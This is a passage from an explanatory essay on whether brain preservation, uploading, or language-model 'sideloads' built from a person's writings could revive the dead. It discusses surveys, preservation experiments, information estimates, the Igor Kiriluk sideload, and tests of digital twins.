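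Hayworth also imagines a man called John who is about to step into a perfect copying machine. John agrees that it makes no difference which of the two resulting Johns a researcher pricks with a pin. Afterwards, the John who is about to be pricked is afraid and the other is relieved. Hayworth considers this illogical, because only trivial differences separate them. He attributes their reactions to an instinct to protect one body, which did not evolve to deal with copies.

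A pessimist can accept what he says about the surgery. The patient wakes up with the same brain, so the operation shows that people can survive a pause in brain activity, as reactivation requires, but not that they can survive the destruction of the brain. The argument about uniqueness has a similar gap. Chalmers and his exact twin are still two people, so a pessimist can deny that Ruth's upload is Ruth without finding anything unique in her experience. The frightened John also has a physical reason to care about his own arm, because it is connected to his brain and the other John's is not.

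According to The New Atlantis, the philosopher Patrick Hopkins supports using technology to transform human beings but thinks uploading will not preserve personal identity. He argues that people who hope it will are treating the mind as dualists do, which contradicts their own materialism. Hayworth makes much the same accusation against people who refuse uploading, because he thinks they cannot accept that they are physical machines.

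Hayworth's example of Clive Wearing is a difficult case for his own view. Brain damage destroyed Wearing's memories of his past and his ability to form new ones, and he filled notebooks with entries saying that he was conscious for the first time. Hayworth uses the case to show how little the momentary self contains. But if the memory self is what counts, Wearing lost a great deal of it, and most of us would still say that he survived. Hayworth could reply that Wearing kept other parts of it, since he could still play the piano.

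Hayworth concedes that science supplies facts and that each of us must decide what to regard as our true self. If so, someone who identifies with their living brain has not made a scientific error by refusing. The aneurysm story is more convincing as an argument about risk. The man was likely to die anyway, so even a small chance of survival was worth taking. A dying person who is unsure about uploading could reason the same way, although the chance is less attractive if good preservation means dying early, on a chosen day.

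### What a preserved brain contains

Hayworth wrote that accepted models of the brain "unequivocally support" the feasibility of uploading. Neuroscientists are much less certain. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, received answers from 312 of them in late 2024. Of these, 33 came from a list of specialists in how the brain stores memories and 279 from the abstract booklets of a computational neuroscience conference. The main questions concerned different things:

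| What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|
| Long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in neural connections and their strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details | 70.5% agreed |
| With enough scientific knowledge, someone could read at least one specific, non-trivial memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its molecules | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
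| A brain successfully preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories in theory | Median probability 41% |
| A map of one animal's brain, plus recordings of brain activity from others of its species, could in theory yield an emulation that reproduces its long-term memory behavior | Median probability 40% |
| The same, but with recordings from that animal's own brain cells | Median probability 62% |

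The 70.5% figure is about where memories are, and someone can agree with that view while doubting that anyone could ever read them. The answers behind the 41% median are split, with one cluster around 75% and another around 10%. An emulation would need far more information than decoding a few memories, yet the two medians are almost the same. Perhaps many respondents think that structure preserves either most of what matters or very little. The last two rows matter for reconstruction because builders who have only the preserved brain must infer how its cells behaved from other people's cells.

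In October 2025, 334 US physicians gave a median estimate of 25.5% for the probability that preservation under ideal conditions would retain enough neural information for future revival. This is lower than the neuroscientists' figure but does not directly contradict it, because the physicians were asked about revival and the neuroscientists about decoding some memories.

Both surveys came from people involved in preservation. In their preprint, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclosed a grant from CryoDAO, a Swiss research association. Kendziorra sat on CryoDAO's board and ran Tomorrow Biostasis, which sells preservation, while McKenzie worked for the nonprofit Oregon Brain Preservation. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the conference group responded. However, the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so preservation enthusiasts had no obvious reason to respond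 at a higher rate.

A direct test would be to teach an animal something, such as the route through a maze, preserve its brain, and have someone read the route from the tissue. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues still described decoding memories from a preserved brain as a future possibility. The closest achievement they cite is other researchers' computer model of a fruit fly's brain, built from electron microscope images of preserved slices. The model partly reproduced the fly's feeding behavior. But feeding is instinctive, so the model is evidence that wiring stores what flies have in common, while Ruth's builders would need what she had learned.

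### The first minutes after death

Ideal conditions are hard to achieve for people because aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, in its original form, begins while the animal is anesthetized and its heart is still beating. Hayworth supervised Song for three days while she preserved a rabbit and a pig this way. He then imaged randomly chosen samples and, with the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, judged the brains traceable, meaning that one could follow each synapse back to its neurons. Song won the Brain Preservation Foundation's prizes for both animals. Hayworth was already a committed advocate of uploading, but the foundation released all the images, so others can check them.

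The law does not let anyone do this to a patient. Nectome's newer protocol is for terminally ill people who choose assisted death, and work on the body starts only after they are declared legally dead. Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* reproduces the abstract of the company's 2026 preprint, which describes pig brains preserved in a traceable state after cardiac arrest. The team concluded that blood washout must begin within about 14 minutes of the arrest.

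Kalfus, Ward and colleagues report in *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* (2026) that this figure comes from three pigs. Preservation succeeded in one after 13.8 minutes without blood flow and failed in two after 18.3 and 22.8 minutes. So even for these animals, the limit could have been anywhere between about 14 and 18 minutes. Their review of 60 studies found that delay makes it harder to get fluid through the brain, but it found no consistent sharp cutoff. Ward and Wróbel, two of the four authors, work for Nectome.

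Starting preservation before the heart stops would remove most of the delay. Among the physicians surveyed, 44.3% supported this for patients who choose both preservation and assisted dying, and 28.8% opposed it.

The results in people have so far been poor. Song preserved the brain of a 46-year-old man with ALS, a fatal nerve disease, about 90 minutes after his assisted death. She calls it the best-preserved whole human brain she has seen. Fluid never reached some regions, and Hayworth judged that even images from a region it had reached well were not traceable. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes a woman autopsied 20 hours after her death. Synapses were still visible in a sample of her brain, but small cavities had formed throughout the tissue.

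Damage of this kind does not prove that the information is gone. A superintelligence like the one Chalmers imagines might work out where a broken connection used to lead. Where the tissue held no clue, it would have to rely on what human brains are generally like, or on other records of the person. Builders may have both a preserved brain and such records. Igor Kiriluk's brain, for example, is in storage, and others have already modeled him from texts. The worse the damage, the more of the upload's mind would have to come from the texts.

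## A rebuild from writings, recordings and testimony

When neither the brain nor a scan of it survives, builders have to work from what the person wrote, said and did, and from what other people remember. In *Survival as a Digital Ghost*, the philosopher Steinhart (2007) imagined a program for this purpose whose main parts are a diary and an animator. The diary is a timeline of the person's life that stores photographs, conversations, messages, locations and vital signs. The animator is an AI program that uses the diary to reconstruct what it was like to be the person at a chosen moment. A visitor could set it to age 10 and talk to the person as a child. Set to age 70, it should have forgotten much of that childhood, as the person would have, even though the diary still contains it.

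Steinhart writes that you survive as your ghost because it carries information about your life. This is a weak sense of survival, since he thinks people also survive in photographs and films, though more superficially. He does not argue that the ghost is numerically the same person, and he suggests that numerical identity may matter less than "personal presence", the ghost's ability to perceive the world and act in it much as you did. A realistic enough ghost might count as a new person with its own rights.

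He also proposed a personalized Turing test, in which a friend or relative exchanges typed messages with either the person or the ghost. The ghost passes if the friend or relative is convinced that it is the person. He imagined that in 2026 people would wear recorders almost all the time and play video games about buying groceries or a car, so that software could study their choices. Language models have turned out to need less of this data, because they learn how people talk from ordinary text and developers can then adapt them to one person.

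### Recovering a mind from its outputs

Inferring a mind from its behavior is an inverse problem, because we know the effects and want the cause. *Digital Immortality* (Turchin, 2018) illustrates this with the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. The obvious rule, n², gives 36 as the next number, but n² + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) produces the same five numbers and then 156. We prefer the first rule because it is simpler, but we have no similar reason to think that Einstein's mind was the simplest one that could have produced his letters.

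Turchin estimates that 70 years of behavior would provide about 5,000 times less information than the brain contains. He assumes that a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and that describing each takes at least 1 kilobit, which comes to 10¹⁷ bits, or about 10¹⁶ bytes. For behavior, mostly speech and posture, he allows 1 kilobyte a second, or about 2 × 10¹² bytes over 70 years. He concludes that nobody could recover a full connectome from behavior.

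Both of his figures look too high. Naming two neurons out of 100 billion takes about 73 bits, and the strength of the synapse between them adds about 4.7 bits, according to a 2015 estimate by Bartol and colleagues based on synapse sizes in rats. So 100 bits per synapse might be enough. But Turchin allows 8,000 bits a second for human behavior, while Zheng and Meister put it at only about ten. At their rate, a 70-year life produces less than 3 gigabytes, and the shortfall grows from 5,000-fold to about 450,000-fold. Even if the builders knew all the wiring and needed only the synapse strengths, the shortfall would be about 20,000-fold.

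Turchin replies that identity may need far less than the connectome, since people lose brain cells and forget things every day without becoming someone else. He cites a 1986 estimate by Thomas Landauer that conscious memory holds about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. A lifetime of behavior at ten bits a second contains about 20 times that, so it could in principle express everything a person remembers, though people repeat themselves and leave much unsaid. Turchin sets a target of 1 gigabyte, but he thinks most of that is junk and that about 10 megabytes, or 10,000 pages, might capture what is distinctive and important about a person.

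He proposes two standards for a good enough copy. The strict one allows the copy to differ from the original by no more than a person changes during a night's sleep, which he puts very roughly at 0.1%. The mild one allows a difference as large as forgetting the past year, and he expects reconstruction to meet only this standard. But the size of an error is a poor guide to its importance. Someone who forgets the past year keeps their temperament and earlier memories, while a reconstruction with just as much wrong might have a different temperament and false memories of childhood.

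Some records, such as handwriting, can also identify a person but reveal little about how their brain produced them. Turchin compares such records to a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer derives from a file. Anyone with the file can check that it matches the code, but reconstructing the file from the code is infeasible. A superintelligence might therefore have to generate candidate minds and test each one against the archive, and several quite different minds might pass.

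Private thoughts may leave no trace. *AI Reading Group Thoughts (2/?)*, a blog post about a discussion of reconstruction, gives the examples of dreams that someone never mentioned and opinions they never had a reason to voice. The post also suggests that human minds may vary in so few independent ways that observable traits determine the hidden ones. One participant thought hidden thought processes might follow from everything else, much as an alien engineer who had only watched videos of cars might build one with an internal combustion engine. But the alien would have no way to work out arbitrary details, such as what was in the glove compartment.

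### Guessed memories and partial survival

A commenter on the post remembered the faces of some people at the gym the day before, and asked whether anyone could reconstruct that memory from online traces and friends' recollections. The post's author thought not, but added that an AI could recreate it if it happened to have information about who had been there. The recreated memory might be right about every face, but it would come from something like the gym's entry log rather than from the commenter having seen those people.

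An exact copy made from a brain scan is different, because the experience left a trace in the brain and the trace shaped the copy. In ordinary life, too, a man whose sister has described his second birthday party may picture it accurately, but we would not normally say that he remembers it. The rebuilt person could not tell recovered memories from good guesses, since both would feel the same. Only the builders could tell them apart, provided they had kept track of which were which.

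A person may partly survive if some of the upload's mind comes from the original and the rest is guesswork. *Resurrection through simulation*, an online essay, imagines a superintelligence simulating part of history, including its people, so that it agrees with all the surviving evidence. It argues that if recreating a particular person is better than creating an arbitrary one, then recreating someone roughly like them is better too, and "the closer the better". A commenter worried that any match would be a coincidence, and the author replied that a simulation constrained by evidence would not match by coincidence alone. This is fair for the details that the evidence settles, but the simulation would have to fill in the others.

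Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, develop a graded view from Parfit's work. The more psychological connections hold between a person and a replica, the more of the person continues in it. With only a few, the replica extends a "sliver" of the person, which is too little to count as survival. They also suggest that for one person's beliefs and desires to live on in somebody else, the second person may have to acquire them from the first rather than arrive at similar ones independently. If the same condition applies to replicas, even an accurate guess about the person's beliefs or desires adds nothing to survival.

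Slivers are common, though. Karpus and Strasser accept that someone changed by reading Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* may carry a sliver of him. A poor replica of Einstein might therefore preserve no more of him than a devoted physics student does.

Degrees of survival are also hard to reconcile with how we fear future pain. Suppose that 40% of the rebuilt Einstein's mind comes from the archive and that he is going to have a toothache. Einstein could hardly have expected to feel 40% of the toothache, since somebody will feel all of it. This is less of a problem for a deflationary view, on which there are only more or fewer links between the original and the rebuilt person. But anyone who wants to know whether they will be the one in pain will find partial survival difficult to understand.

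### The model of Igor Kiriluk

People are already building crude models of this kind. Turchin and Sitelew's *Sideloading* (2024) describes making a model of a person by giving a language model a large file of facts and texts about them. The person then talks to the model and corrects it. The term "sideloading" comes from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*. After about a month's work on a sideload of himself, Turchin estimated that it got 70% of facts right, was 20% accurate on style and personality, and had close to zero ability to produce original insights.

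Igor Kiriluk, who organized Moscow's first effective altruism meetup, died in 2022. In January 2026 his friend Sergey Kamenev dreamed that a sideload of him existed, and Turchin began making one, which Kiriluk could not correct. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* puts the archive at about 4,000 pages, less than half of the 10,000 that Turchin had thought might be enough. That is about 3 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The archive includes 2,000 pages of private communications and 1,300 pages of scientific publications, but only two long videos. Turchin had permission from the holder of Kiriluk's digital rights and guessed that Kiriluk would have agreed.

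Claude Code, the AI tool that wrote most of the software, also wrote an overview of how the software works. For each reply, the system loads its memory of past conversations and a file of current facts, then searches the archive for relevant material. Other components write short notes on Kiriluk's situation, mood, background thoughts and bodily sensations, and another sets how willingly he answers. Claude plans the reply, Google's Gemini drafts it using the notes and the archive, and Claude edits the draft. Alone, Claude wrote too cleanly to sound like Kiriluk, and Gemini drifted out of character. The system then makes a picture of him in a virtual garden and updates its files. The overview is not reliable in every detail. It gives 15 to 30 seconds for a full reply, but Turchin gives three to five minutes.

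Kiriluk kept no diaries, so the archive contains little about his inner life. The software partly makes up for this by drawing sensations and states of mind at random, with some more likely than others. It then blocks each one for a while to avoid repetition. These random choices are weaker than the guesses a superintelligence might make, because they are not based on evidence of what he felt at a given moment.

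Kamenev thought the model conveyed Kiriluk's style, slang and interests very accurately, and Turchin reports that a few close friends "feel him" in it. Kamenev had literally dreamed of the model, so his praise is weak evidence. Others reacted badly, and Turchin attributes this mostly to their beliefs about consciousness or to Christianity. The model often forgets things and keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished PhD. An early version would accept that one of his articles had already been published, then later say that he ought to finish it. Turchin still has to correct errors by hand every day.

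The model also writes about what its existence feels like, and readers argued over whether such words express any feeling. One commenter thought they almost certainly do not. When Balzac wrote about a character weeping over his dead lover, he may have felt a little of the grief, but he was also working on his sentences. A language model probably learns an even simpler way to produce the same words. The commenter thought that even a real brain upload might lose its experiences if engineers kept simplifying it while preserving what it said.

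Turchin agreed that the model's reports are not evidence of real emotion. He noted that a person has a constant stream of sights, sounds and bodily sensations, while the sideload only writes text about the last few minutes. But he suggested that the human in the conversation "donates" the capacity to experience through empathy, as a writer does to a character, and mentioned reports that Flaubert tasted arsenic while writing Emma Bovary's death. If so, the feelings belong to the human in the conversation. Chalmers's argument that an upload would be conscious does not apply to the model either, because the model does not reproduce the functional organization of the person's brain.

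### Testing replicas of living people

Tests on living people are better evidence than the impressions of friends, because researchers can compare the model's answers with the person's own. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports two such tests. Park and colleagues gave models people's interviews and survey answers, then had them predict the same people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes. The models predicted the answers 86% as accurately as the participants repeated them when asked again. Twin-2K-500, a project with more than 500 answers from each person, reached 71.7% accuracy, or about 88% of the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers.

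High accuracy does not require much information about the individual. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, a model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which someone shuffles the predictions among the participants. The average and spread of the answers stay the same, but each prediction now belongs to the wrong person. A rebuild has to reproduce the link between a particular person and their answers, which the shuffling destroys.

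The models do badly on this measure. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with their digital twins on 164 outcomes and found an average correlation of 0.197, where 1 would mean that the twins reproduced the differences between people perfectly. A correlation of that size accounts for about 4% of the variation. The twins also differed from one another less than the people did, so a person rebuilt from such a model would tend to be more ordinary than the original.

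In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to adapt a small language model in several ways. Seven acquaintances and five strangers then ranked the model's replies alongside the volunteer's real ones. The acquaintances most often ranked the real reply first, while the strangers preferred one of the machine versions. Anyone judging a rebuilt Einstein today would be in the strangers' position. Adding more years of messages made the replies match the volunteer's wording more closely, but only up to about eight years, perhaps because the volunteer had changed since writing the older messages.

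A newer system did better with people who knew its subject. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built it from ten years of one team member's messages and tested it on 20 of that person's friends and colleagues. In typed chats, the judges picked the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system competed against friends imitating the same person, the judges picked the system in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance, though with so few rounds only a large difference would have shown up. The players also had to discuss set topics, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, because personal questions would have revealed their identities. The test therefore measured manner much more than memory, so a model could do well without information about most of the person's past.

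### What a replica can preserve

A replica might be worth having even if it is not the person. In *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, Iglesias, Earp and colleagues (2024) consider three reasons for wanting to live longer: to go on having experiences, to leave a legacy, and to be there for particular people. They assume that language models have no experiences. A model trained on someone's words therefore cannot help with the first, but it might partly serve the other two.

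Iglesias and colleagues imagine a novelist with Alzheimer's disease who has written 80% of her last book. She trains a model on all her work, gives it a detailed outline of the ending, and asks her spouse to run it after she dies. If she would have approved of the result, they think it fair to say that she finished the novel through the model. The example is convincing largely because she planned the ending herself. Without her outline, the model would have had to guess how she wanted the book to end, and it would be harder to call the ending hers.

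They call the link between a person and an unconscious replica Relation-D. It resembles the psychological continuity that Parfit valued, but the replica does not experience its memories and desires. To test whether this link could give anyone a selfish reason to care, they describe someone who has seconds to live before a nuclear missile strikes and can press a button to create a perfect but unconscious replica of themselves. They are unsure whether pressing it would make sense for the person's own sake. If it would, the reason would have to be that the replica could complete the person's projects, since it could not enjoy anything on their behalf. *The Authenticity Requirement* (2025) replies that using digital twins to pursue legacies and relationships can defeat its own purpose.

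Karpus and Strasser suggest that an unconscious replica, even if it contains no part of the person, might also pass some of their beliefs and desires on to the living, as a book does. A chatbot can hold far more about someone than most books. But people may not want this. Strasser helped make a chatbot of the philosopher Daniel Dennett from his writings, and even experts found it difficult to tell its answers from his. Dennett had agreed on the condition that the chatbot would not outlive him, and the team deleted it after he died in 2024.

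### Who would be rebuilt

Chalmers doubts that our successors would want to rebuild all of the billions of people who have lived, or even everyone who left records. Someone who hopes to be chosen could leave money in an account that earns compound interest, but money may have no value after an intelligence explosion. *Resurrection through simulation* suggests that people would begin with those they care about most, such as relatives and lost loved ones. This would favor people with devoted descendants over people with large archives. One commenter on the reading group post doubted that rebuilding the dead would be a priority, since a system capable of it might have better uses for its resources.

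Chalmers's own strategy is to write about the singularity and uploading in the hope that our successors will reconstruct him, "if only to prove me wrong". His articles would also help with the reconstruction, but they would provide much more information about his views on uploading than about his childhood.
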